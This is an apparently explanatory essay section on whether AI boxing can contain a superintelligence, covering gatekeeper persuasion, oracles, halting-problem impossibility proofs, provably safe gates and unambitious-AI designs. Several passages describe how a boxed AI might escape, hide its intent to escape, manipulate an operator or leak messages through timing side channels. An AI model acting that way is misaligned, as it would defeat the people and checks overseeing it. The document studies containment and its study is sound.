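Builders could close all the escape routes by sealing the box. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never letting anyone near them. The AI would then be safe, but it couldn't help people with problems such as curing cancer.

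Suppose instead that the AI is allowed to talk to one person, Alice, and its owners hope she will use its advice to build technology that no human could invent. She will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Alice then serves as the AI's arms and legs. She might, for example, build a machine that makes a vaccine without knowing that it also makes something else.

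This argument doesn't require Alice to release the AI, because she can be loyal and still do what it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares's *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* makes a similar comparison with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence probably could also talk Alice into releasing it, as people have done with gatekeepers in role-playing games.

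The owners might try to avoid this by using the AI only to answer questions, a design researchers call an oracle. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that an oracle's advice can change the outcome it concerns. If an oracle predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. An oracle with its own goals could choose among several predictions, each of which would come true if people believed it.

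Chalmers reaches a similar dilemma by considering a "leakproof" system, in which AIs live in a simulated world and nothing can leak out. People have to observe that world to benefit from it, but observing it lets information out, so a leakproof system is either impossible or pointless. He adds that information must not leak in either, since an AI that knew enough about people could work out what would persuade them to release it. Training an AI on large amounts of Internet text already breaks this condition.

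The factual claim requires more than a leak of information, though. Someone who reads a single average at the end of a simulation lets out much less information than someone who talks to the AIs inside. Chalmers considers observed simulations the greatest danger, and he thinks a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed. He still recommends virtual worlds for earlier AIs, because an imperfect box is safer than none. He therefore comes close to accepting the factual claim but rejects the priority claim.

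The dilemma is weaker if Alice can check plans she couldn't have invented. A person may need an hour to solve a sudoku but only a minute to check the answer. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field. Yudkowsky had argued that people can't check a plan whose effects depend on facts they don't know, and that any plan powerful enough to stop others from building a dangerous AI would depend on such facts.

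Christiano's point is strongest where Alice only needs to know whether something works. She can test whether a new drug lowers blood pressure much more easily than she could have invented it. Showing that the drug has no other effects is harder, especially if its inventor is trying to hide something. Most experience of checking research comes from checking the work of colleagues who make honest mistakes, so it may be a poor guide to checking the work of a hostile superintelligence.

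Even Christiano agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about the period before such AIs exist, because he expects weaker AIs to do a lot of useful work then, including on alignment.

### Whether owners would keep it boxed

Yudkowsky and Soares now think the debate about gatekeepers is out of date, because owners won't box a profitable AI. An AI that can read customers' email and use the web earns more than one that can't. Companies already connect their AIs to the Internet and let them run code, and people can't effectively monitor so many interactions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a more reckless company would overtake one that kept its AI tightly constrained.

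Vinge made the same argument in 1993 about rules built into an AI's mind. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the AI less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous models. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is very safe too, but building one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

This supports the design rule, because an AI that is safe only inside a box becomes dangerous when its owner lets it out. It doesn't support the factual claim, because it doesn't affect whether a good box would hold a superintelligence. The prediction also depends on the owner's incentives, which governments can change. Laboratories that study dangerous viruses would save money without containment, but regulators make them pay for it. But Chalmers thinks it is probably inevitable that someone will eventually produce an unconfined AI more intelligent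 than people, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

### A small risk, repeated

An owner who does use a box needs it to hold every day. If the box has an independent chance *p* of failing each day, its chance of lasting *n* days is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A box with a 0.1% daily chance of failure therefore has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 days, and it will probably fail within two years. A 99% chance of lasting 1,000 days requires a daily risk of about one in 100,000, and a 99% chance of lasting a century requires a daily risk of about one in 3.6 million.

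The risk also grows with the number of boxes. Running ten of these boxes for 100 days gives the same 37% chance that none fails. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes keeping many superintelligences in isolation while people try to align them, and lists the greater overall risk of escape among its limitations.

Yampolskiy has compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument from an interview, guaranteeing safety would mean creating the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance after a disaster. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. But the record of buggy software doesn't rule out a box that lasts a century the way physics rules out perpetual motion, and many bugs would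 not let an AI escape. This leaves open whether mathematics rules out such a box.

The 37% figure also depends on the days being independent. If the only risk were a 0.1% chance that the builders had left a fatal flaw, and the AI would find any such flaw on the first day, the box would have a 99.9% chance of lasting 1,000 days, because a box that survived the first day would hold for good. An AI that thinks a million times faster than people could do the equivalent of 2,700 years of human thinking that day, so the first day may well be the most dangerous. Later risks would come mainly from changes, such as new software, new guards or a more capable AI.

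The calculation also assumes that every failure is irreversible. If guards could reverse nine failures out of ten, the chance of getting through 1,000 days without an irreversible one would be about 90%.

### Whether the AI wants to get out

A daily escape risk of 0.1% might be realistic if a superintelligence is trying to get out of its box, but far too high if it has no interest in leaving. The arguments from speed and uncontainability also depend on the AI looking for a way out. The dilemma of use depends only on the AI wanting something its owners would prevent. If the AI only wants Alice to make a safe vaccine, she does no harm by carrying out its plan.

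The usual reason to expect an AI to try to escape is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reasons to seek the same useful things. Russell's coffee example is about staying switched on, but leaving a box could also help an AI achieve many different goals by giving it more resources and more ways to act. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a chess program whose only goal is to win. However, an ordinary chess program won't protect its off-switch or act outside the game, because it considers only chess moves.

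An AI may also consider escaping and decide against it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses an objection by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argues that randomly chosen desires would bias an agent towards certain choices but not guarantee them. He does find a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, which would favour leaving a box. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that instrumental convergence needs substantial further assumptions before it can show that shutting down an AI will be catastrophically difficult. The argument that an AI would escape a box has the same gap. Money helps people achieve most of their goals, but few rob banks, because they have other ways to get it and other things they care about.

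A box needs to be strong only if the AI inside it wants to escape, but the AI's builders may not know whether it does. An AI that wanted to escape would have a reason to hide this until it was confident of succeeding.

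## Whether mathematics proves containment impossible

Fast thinking, surprising moves and persuadable gatekeepers are reasons to expect a box to fail, but they don't prove that it must. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues tried to prove that containment is impossible in principle, arguing that it requires a calculation no computer can perform. Their argument builds on a result about ordinary programs that Alan Turing proved in the 1930s.

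### The halting problem

Some programs stop, such as one that counts down from ten to zero, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. It is often hard to tell which a program will do. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from four upwards and stops only if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop.

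The halting problem is to find a single procedure that can determine, in a finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

Turing showed that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues illustrate this with a librarian whose catalogue lists whether each book will ever have a sequel. One author looks up his own book and does the opposite of what the catalogue predicts, so the catalogue is wrong about his book either way.

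The proof does the same with programs. Suppose someone writes a procedure called Halt that solves the halting problem. They could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If Halt outputs "stops", Contrary loops forever, and if Halt outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops.

The programmer gives Contrary its own text. If Halt outputs "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if Halt outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops, so Halt is wrong either way. A different procedure might judge Contrary correctly, but a programmer could write another contrary program to defeat that procedure.

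### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligence as a program *R* that receives data *D* about the world and acts on the world according to its output. To contain it, people must stop it from acting when it would do harm and let it act otherwise. They therefore need a function, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and correctly reports whether *R* would harm people when given *D*. The proof that no such function exists has five steps:

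1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, without knowing whether *T* stops.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, does something that harms people.
3. *T* can't hurt anyone while it runs in isolation, so HaltHarm does harm if *T* stops and does none if *T* runs forever.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. If the result is "harmful", *T* stops, and if it is "harmless", *T* never stops.
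5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer correctly for all of them. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it ever prints the letter X. The theorem doesn't cover questions about how a program is written, such as whether its text is longer than a page. Alfonseca and colleagues add that no general test could recognize superintelligence either, so people might not know when it had arrived.

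The proof establishes that every harm-checker will, for some program, either never finish or give the wrong answer. It doesn't show that any real AI is such a program. The Max Planck Society's press release about the work, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, obscures this difference by saying that no single algorithm can determine "whether an AI would produce harm to the world". This is true if it means that no algorithm can do so for every possible AI, but it sounds like a claim about any AI that someone might build.

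Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues published the argument in a journal as *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). The abstract described "total containment" as impossible, where the preprint had referred only to containment. The next month, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts that the paper concerns mathematical impossibility but denies that the paper rules out practical work on safety.

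Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to a superintelligence by assuming that it could simulate any other program and has at least one way to harm people. But their proof requires an AI that would do harm as soon as some arbitrary calculation ended, and an AI could simulate any program its users chose without ever behaving that way. Similarly, a laptop with enough memory can run any program, but its owner knows it won't print anything if it has no printer.

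The paper also compares containment with the search for "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No general procedure can identify them. In 2016 about forty programs with five internal states remained unresolved, and according to the paper, judging a superintelligence would be harder still. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof. People can therefore solve particular cases of a problem that has no general solution, although a superintelligence would be a vastly larger case.

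### Refusing whatever a checker cannot certify

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment so that a checker must approve every harmless program. Their proof does not apply to a checker that may refuse some harmless programs. A checker that refused everything would never approve a harmful program, though it would be useless. A more practical example is the eBPF verifier in Linux, which checks small programs before they run inside the core of the operating system and rejects any it cannot prove safe.

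Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out what such a checker has to give up. He assumes that programs can perform any computation and run without a time limit, that the rules concern only a program's visible behavior, and that every approval needs finite evidence that a machine can check.

His main example is a rule that a program must never open a safe. A record of the program's run so far can prove that it has broken the rule, but not that it never will. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens the safe if it finds one. The program obeys the rule only if the conjecture is true, so proving that it obeys the rule would also prove the conjecture.

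Pérez-Acle proves that no set of approval rules, however long, can certify every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one. He also shows how to construct a safe program, about as long as the rules, that a given set of reliable rules will fail to certify. The program searches for evidence that the rules certify it, and opens the safe if it finds any. Reliable rules can't certify it, so it searches forever and the safe stays shut.

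Excluding that program loses nothing, since it does nothing useful. Reliable rules must also exclude infinitely many other safe programs, but the theorem doesn't show how many of them people would want. Alfonseca and colleagues think the loss would be too great. They accept that engineers can prove properties of restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that an AI able to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. This argument is a judgement about usefulness and not part of their theorem.

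They also overlook that an AI's output can be simple enough to check even when the AI itself is too complicated. A superintelligence might propose a railway timetable, and an ordinary program could confirm that no two trains would use the same track at once. A vaccine recipe is much harder to check for hidden effects. Builders could therefore restrict an AI to outputs they can check, but they might have to give up the help they most wanted.

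Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs to see how often the difficulty arises in practice. Only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs (24 instructions), watching the first eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Watching 128 steps missed none among programs of any length. He concludes that the problem comes from programs written to defeat the checker rather than typical ones. This is only partly reassuring, because a superintelligence that wanted to escape might write such programs. A checker that rejects every program it can't certify as safe would still stop them.

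A rule against leaking secrets is harder to enforce. Pérez-Acle imagines a program that receives one of two secret memos and must publish the same report in either case. If one report has a line that the other lacks, the program may have leaked the secret, or it may just not have printed that line in the other report yet. So watching the program can't always confirm a leak, let alone rule one out. This matters for boxes because they often have to keep information in as well as prevent forbidden actions.

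### Programs that always stop

Melo and colleagues would restrict the AI itself. They accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI is safe, but point out that designers don't have to build an arbitrary one. Designers could start with parts they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. They could build an unlimited number of different AIs this way.

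Their main requirement is that the AI always stops. A basic neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations for each input. There are 2^*L* possible inputs of *L* bits, so a checker could in principle try them all. This is impractical even for short inputs. An input of 300 bits, or about 38 typed characters, has some 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

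The authors therefore suggest checking each output as the AI produces it. A second program, the judge, approves or rejects the output, and the system replaces a rejected output with a harmless one. If the AI and the judge both always finish running, the system will never release anything that the judge rejects. The main practical difficulty, according to the authors, is writing a judge that can recognize harm.

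An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes another problem, caused by loops. A chatbot writes until it produces a marker that ends its answer, and it might never produce one, so developers set a maximum length. An agent runs the chatbot repeatedly, and this larger loop may have no limit. The judge may also approve every step but miss the combined effect, such as a hundred small payments that together empty an account.

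Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest allowing only about 32 final states, so that specialists could examine each one. They also consider a penalty for running too long that is larger than anything the AI could gain by continuing.

None of this makes an AI safe by itself, because a program can send one disastrous message and then stop. The authors acknowledge that a guarantee of stopping only makes it possible to decide whether an AI is aligned, and that the decision may still take far too long. Their result is more limited than the paper's title suggests. It removes an obstacle in principle for a restricted class of AIs, which is enough to show that the impossibility proof doesn't cover every AI.

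### Real machines are finite

Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*m* states. If it receives no new input and runs for more than 2^*m* steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat forever. A checker could therefore, in principle, determine whether the computer ever stops or does something forbidden.

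This doesn't help much in practice. A memory of a million bits is only 125 kilobytes, but its number of possible states has more than 300,000 digits. Pérez-Acle also proves that clever analysis can't always avoid a long computation. Suppose programs may run for at most an hour. A programmer can write a program that runs the checker on its own code, opens the safe if the checker approves it, and does nothing otherwise. If the checker finishes well within the hour, its verdict on this program is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take roughly the full hour on some programs.

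It could spend that hour running the program in a sandbox. The delay would be reasonable for a program that works alone on a fixed task. But an AI that talks to people or reacts to the news will receive inputs that aren't available during the test, so the test can't show everything it will do.

### Isolation without prediction

Boxing requires only that nothing harmful can get out. It doesn't require a function that predicts harm, just as a prison wall doesn't require anyone to predict which prisoners would commit crimes outside.

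The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues assumes that the computer is isolated. In the third step, the arbitrary program *T* is harmless while it runs because "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". A Turing machine is an abstract computer, so it is isolated by definition, whereas a real computer gives off heat and radio waves. Because the proof assumes isolation, it can't show that isolation is impossible, and it isn't evidence that real computers can be isolated.

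The paper mentions putting an AI in a Faraday cage, but objects that people would lose its benefits. This objection is the dilemma of use again and is unrelated to the halting problem. A gatekeeper who lets some messages out must judge them, but he can refuse any he is unsure about.

Builders can also block a harmful action when the AI attempts it, instead of predicting whether it will. If the only danger is that a program might open a safe, they can fit the safe with a lock the program can't operate. This works when they can specify the harmful action in advance. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that his safe represents one specified event, not harm in general. A boxed AI that persuades someone to build a dangerous machine might never take any action on a list of forbidden ones.

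Alfonseca and colleagues come close to conceding that practical safety doesn't require proof. They note that people use phones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that people could be equally confident about a superintelligence, but write that computability theory can't settle this. Whether a superintelligence can be forcibly constrained therefore still depends on what it could do to real computers and people.

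### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy (2020) remarks in a broader survey, *On Controllability of AI*, that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". He also reports the reply that designers can choose which AI to build. Stuart Russell, for example, thinks people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine that arrived from outer space, but that they don't face that task.

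Yampolskiy thinks that containment in practice may be close to the problem of containing an arbitrary AI. He estimates that about 1% of researchers are safety-minded, because a leading machine-learning conference draws about 10,000 people and its safety workshop may draw only 100. Even if each of them is ten times as productive as other researchers, he puts the chance that one of them builds the first general AI at about 9%. He concludes that there is a 91% chance of having to deal with an arbitrary AI.

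Workshop attendance is a crude measure of who will build an AI and how. Yampolskiy also uses "arbitrary" in two senses. In the theorem, it means that a checker has to handle every possible program, including those written to defeat it. He also applies it to the AI that a company neglecting safety would build, but that is one particular AI, which others may be able to study or confine. His argument is stronger if that AI is a trained network that its makers don't understand, because they would then know little about its goals.

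He argues more broadly that no arrangement can guarantee both safety and human control. His example is a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over when it is safe to do so. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it decides that he needs exercise and takes him to the gym without waiting for an order.

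Yampolskiy's proof that explicit control is impossible uses the order "Disobey!" To obey this order, an AI would have to disobey it, so no machine can carry out every possible order. But a self-driving car that responded to a contradictory order by parking and asking for another would be neither dangerous nor out of control in any sense that matters for containment.

His objection to delegated control is more serious. Under delegated control, people may be safe, but they are no longer in charge. The same objection applies to Hinton's motherly AI. But it concerns giving up control willingly, and it would arise even if a box could hold the AI perfectly. His term "uncontrollability" therefore covers much more than the factual claim that advanced AI cannot be forcibly constrained, and evidence for uncontrollability isn't always evidence that an AI would escape.

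He also holds that people who think control is possible should have to prove it, and that only complete safety is enough when human survival is at stake. Someone deciding whether to build a superintelligence might reasonably demand such proof. But a lack of proof doesn't show that control is impossible, and it gives no reason to leave out a box that would probably help.

Yampolskiy compares permanent control to perpetual motion, and the record of buggy software is only one of his reasons. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he accepts that defenders can "keep up for a while" but thinks the gap in intelligence eventually becomes too large. *Designing for perpetual control* quotes his further argument that an AI may learn and rewrite its own code indefinitely, so people would need a guarantee that every new version is as safe as the last. A mathematical proof that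 permanent control is impossible would have to show that nobody can give such a guarantee for an AI that keeps changing.

### AIs that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, offers a theorem of roughly this kind. He assumes that a truly general AI can perform any computation and can modify itself without a fixed limit. He first argues that no checker for such AIs can do all three of the following: never approve an unsafe AI, recognize every safe one, and finish in a reasonable time. A cautious checker could still do the first and third by refusing some safe AIs.

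He replies to Melo and colleagues that an exhaustive search can in principle settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but no algorithm can do this for all possible finite hardware. All possible hardware includes computers of every size, whereas a laboratory that confines its AI to one data centre only needs to consider systems that fit there. There are finitely many of these, though far too many to search.

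In his theorem about change, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its next version will have the same safety status. The theorem requires a rule that turns each program into its next version based only on what the present one does, not on how its code is written. The rule must also make at least one safe program unsafe. A program that never answers counts as unsafe and must stay so. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because keeping the same status is itself a property of what a program does.

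He concludes that even if people know the present version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In the example, a program counts as safe if it answers every possible input, and the rule produces a new version that answers at most one. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program's status, safe or unsafe, will stay the same, because none can decide whether the program was safe to begin with. But the new version is always unsafe, so anyone who knows that the present version is safe also knows that the next one won't be.

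Other rules do cause the problem Yampolskiy describes. Suppose a safe AI stores a puzzle, and its next version must solve the puzzle before it answers anything. The new version will eventually answer if and only if the puzzle has a solution, and no algorithm can decide for every puzzle whether it has one. So Yampolskiy is right that there can be no general method for approving all future versions in advance.

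An owner can forbid an AI to change itself, or stop it after each proposed change and refuse any new version that nobody has shown to be safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed system can be certified and that an AI can be paused between versions, but he thinks an AI whose behavior has stopped changing is no longer general. By that standard, a person who stopped learning would no longer have general intelligence. A more practical objection is that pausing takes time, and a competitor might not pause. Gumbau Mezquita also acknowledges that his results don't imply that self-modifying AIs are unsafe.

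### The same limits on checking alignment

Rice's theorem applies to "this AI is aligned" just as it does to "this AI will do harm", because both concern what a program does. Melo and colleagues and Gumbau Mezquita present their results as limits on verifying alignment. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses the theorems of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that sufficiently powerful AIs will behave unpredictably, and treats this as a difficulty for alignment.

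These results therefore don't support the priority claim, that designers should work on alignment instead of external constraint. They may even count slightly in favour of boxing, since a box can work without anyone determining whether the AI inside it is safe, while someone who relies on alignment alone needs good reason to believe that the AI's goals are right. A designer can answer that she only has to verify the one AI she is building, but someone who builds a box also only has to verify that one box.

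## The case that walls can hold

Some writers think that people could build and verify a box strong enough to hold a superintelligence. They argue that no amount of intelligence lets an AI break the laws of physics or prove a false theorem.

### A wall made of proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the most powerful tool people have for controlling an AI. They write that an AI can't do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes.

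Suppose a boxed AI can answer questions only through a small program called the gate. If the AI writes exactly "yes", the gate shows "yes" on a screen. If it writes anything else, even a threat or a brilliant speech, the gate shows "no". The proof that the operator can see only these two words is very short and doesn't depend on how clever the AI is, because the program has two branches and each one shows a permitted word.

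The halting problem is no obstacle here, because the designers wrote the gate to be easy to check. They can also calculate how much the AI could communicate through it. One answer allows two possible messages, and twenty answers allow 2²⁰, or about a million.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply this method far more widely, using an idea from the 1990s called proof-carrying code. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must and must not do. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking it is easy. One widely used checker is only about 300 lines long. People who trust the checker don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, so an AI may write both the program and its proof, "but not the proof-checker".

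One plan includes two external constraints. Powerful chips would run only programs that carry a valid proof, and a DNA-synthesis machine would work only if it had a proof of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to prove much about neural networks, which they consider too messy. They would use networks to discover useful methods and then turn those methods into ordinary code. *Provably safe AI*, a review of their paper on the forum LessWrong, points out that training a new network means running it before anyone has proved it safe, which the chips are meant to prevent. The reviewer thinks people might have to contain the unverified network by proving that no information about it can leave the training run except through the process that checks its safety.

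### What the proof leaves out

A proof is only as useful as its specification. In the discussion below the review, one commenter asks how anybody would define "virus", "terrorist" or "help" mathematically. Nobody can even write a formula that calculates, from the colours in a photograph, the probability that it shows a dog. The best available definition is whatever a trained network computes, and using that definition means trusting the network.

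Omohundro replied that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. For example, programs should not expose private information, and robots should not crash into things. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs already follow detailed safety rules, which people could rewrite in a form that machines can check. This answer works better for boxes than for AI safety in general, because "show only yes or no" is much easier to specify than "don't harm humanity".

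The standard reply to the argument from proof is that a proof covers a model of the machine, not the machine itself. The proof about the gate establishes which word appears on the screen but not when it appears, so the AI could use the delay as a side channel. If it can choose to answer after any whole number of seconds from one to sixty, each answer can carry any of 120 messages instead of two. Over twenty answers, the number of possible messages rises from about a million to about 4 × 10⁴¹.

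The designers could make the gate wait exactly a minute before every answer and extend the proof to cover timing. But a real computer also draws power and gives off heat and radio waves. A proof can rule out only the channels included in its model.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this gap. They write that a computation can only approximate a physical system, and they list limiting the error as an unsolved problem. They also hope future work will prove that hardware can detect every physically possible attempt to tamper with it.

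Yampolskiy quotes a further objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". A superintelligence might make that revision itself. But it could use new physics to escape only if it could produce the necessary effect from inside the box, with the hardware it already had.

Tegmark and Omohundro call proof "the only path to controllable AGI" in the subtitle of their paper. They argue that if there is no proof that a finite computer has a safety property, there must be some way to violate that property, and a powerful enough AI may find it. This is true in principle, but a proof may exist and be far too long for anyone to write, so failing to find one doesn't show that the computer is unsafe.

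Proof therefore gives the builders a limited advantage. An AI cannot make the gate's program show a third word, however intelligent it is. To send more, it has to use something the proof's model omits, so the builders can concentrate on looking for such omissions.

### Cheaper proofs

Until recently, verifying software took too much work for most purposes. People have built a whole operating-system core, seL4, with a proof of its properties, but Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort "gargantuan". They were counting on AI to make such work routine.

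Their forecast has held up well. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk with the same title as the review, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI's success rate at verifying programs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write both the program and the proof, it succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27% of the time in Lean, a language for general mathematical proofs.

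In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check proofs, so nobody had to read every line to verify it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof passed several independent checks, and Lean's community certified it the day after its release.

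The length and difficulty of proofs are therefore becoming weaker excuses for leaving a box's software unverified. But mathematicians knew exactly what the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had to establish, because they had agreed on what the hypothesis says since 1859. The builders of a box have to write their own specification, and a flawless proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Progress in mathematics has made the software part of the wall much stronger but left the physical part about where it was, because easier proofs don't establish whether a chip behaves like its model.

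### An AI that knows too little

Builders could also make the AI they confine less dangerous. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) separates an AI's ability to learn from what it has already learned. He compares this ability to that of infants, who can learn any language but start out knowing none.

Drexler assumes a difficult situation. AIs can rapidly improve themselves, nobody understands what is inside them, nobody has solved alignment, and people are going to use them anyway. He proposes the following steps:

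1. Tell an AI that can design other AIs to produce the smallest one that can still learn well. Facts, vocabulary and detailed plans take up space, so the smallest learner should lack them. ("MDL" stands for minimum description length.)
2. Teach each copy of this learner a single specialty from a curriculum that people have checked. One copy might learn aircraft design, for instance, but nothing about language or politics.
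3. Restore the copy to its saved state after each task, so that it can't gradually piece together a picture of the outside world.
4. Combine several specialists for work that none of them could do alone.

An AI that designs aircraft engines doesn't need to know that gatekeepers exist, and it couldn't work out everything it hadn't been taught by intelligence alone. Drexler points out that no learner could guess the vocabulary of English without seeing any English, because the words are accidents of history.

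For the plan to work, the ability to improve AIs must appear before dangerous AIs do, or people must be able to return to an earlier, harmless version and develop it again under control. Otherwise, the AI doing the shrinking might hide its own plans in the result. Drexler replies that the AI could rebuild each part in a simpler form, so nobody would have to understand the old part to discard it. But this works only if that AI cooperates.

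People must also be able to judge what a specialist could infer from its lessons. Drexler thinks this will sometimes be easy, but it may be "extraordinarily hard" when the lessons contain everyday information about the world. Finally, the specialists must remain harmless when combined. Drexler concedes that his techniques can't ensure safety by themselves, because people could assemble safe parts into a system with practically unlimited abilities.

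Drexler calls an AI "superintelligent" if it learns extraordinarily well, even if it knows very little. But an AI that designs aircraft and has never heard of people isn't a superintelligence in the sense of the factual claim. Drexler's plan offers a way to get some of the benefits of a superintelligence without having to contain one. It also differs sharply from how companies train today's leading models, which learn from enormous collections of human writing.

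### An AI whose goal ends at the door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an AI that can learn about the world but has a limited goal. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its answers and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The AI tries to earn as much reward as it can in the current episode. If anyone opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining steps earn no reward.

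Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and the AI persuades the operator to open the door after step 60. The AI loses up to 40 points from the remaining steps, and it gains nothing from whatever it has arranged outside, because the rewards for that episode are already settled. It therefore has a reason to stay in the room and work. An AI whose goal was to collect reward forever would instead have a reason to take over the world to protect its supply.

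The AI has to learn that its situation is like this, though, and it might learn something slightly different. It could come to believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the one the operator gave. It might then try to trick the operator into having someone alter that memory after he leaves.

Cohen and colleagues address this by making the AI favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ units of memory begins with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model that uses ten extra units starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Keeping track of the outside world during an episode should take extra memory, so the AI should prefer a model in which nothing outside matters until the door opens. They prove that as β gets closer to zero, the probability that the AI eventually settles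 permanently on harmless models approaches one.

The proof requires all of the following:

- No information can leave the room during an episode.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- The true description of the world is among the models the AI considers. This means simulating the whole world alongside many alternatives, so nobody could actually run the AI.
- Any accurate but harmful model needs more memory than the true one. As partial support, Cohen and colleagues found that successful game-playing programs tended to use more memory in larger environments.

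Even then, the guarantee applies only in the long run and gives no date by which the AI will be harmless. A later paper on the same design, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal arguments about the period before that.

Like the halting argument, this proof assumes isolation and can't show that anyone could achieve it. But it shows that a wall can reduce an AI's motive to escape as well as its opportunity. Even a small leak would give the AI both a way to affect the outside world during the episode and a reason to do so.

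The AI could still mislead the operator, because it benefits from impressing him whether or not its answers are right. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, since people can discover the mistakes and try again. They suggest asking the AI in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal. Relying on later correction is reasonable for a flawed research plan, but less so for a vaccine that millions of people have already taken.

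### Security without certainty

Computer security engineers work out what an attacker can do, then try to make an attack slow, expensive and easy to notice. They seldom expect a perfect wall. Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, have applied this approach to superintelligence.

Gruetzemacher (2026) recounts in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that Geist and Moon (2025) set out to identify fundamental limits that apply even to superintelligent computers. Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater then proposed building safeguards on such limits. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, they present this as a hypothesis and say that perfect containment may never exist.

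In one thought experiment, two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange a message without an AI called AIvan reading it. AIvan is more powerful at each step, and Alice and Bob add another defence in response. If AIvan can find encryption keys stored on a computer, they move the keys offline. Later they add stronger encryption and shielding against radio waves. When AIvan can invent new physics, they use a one-time pad.

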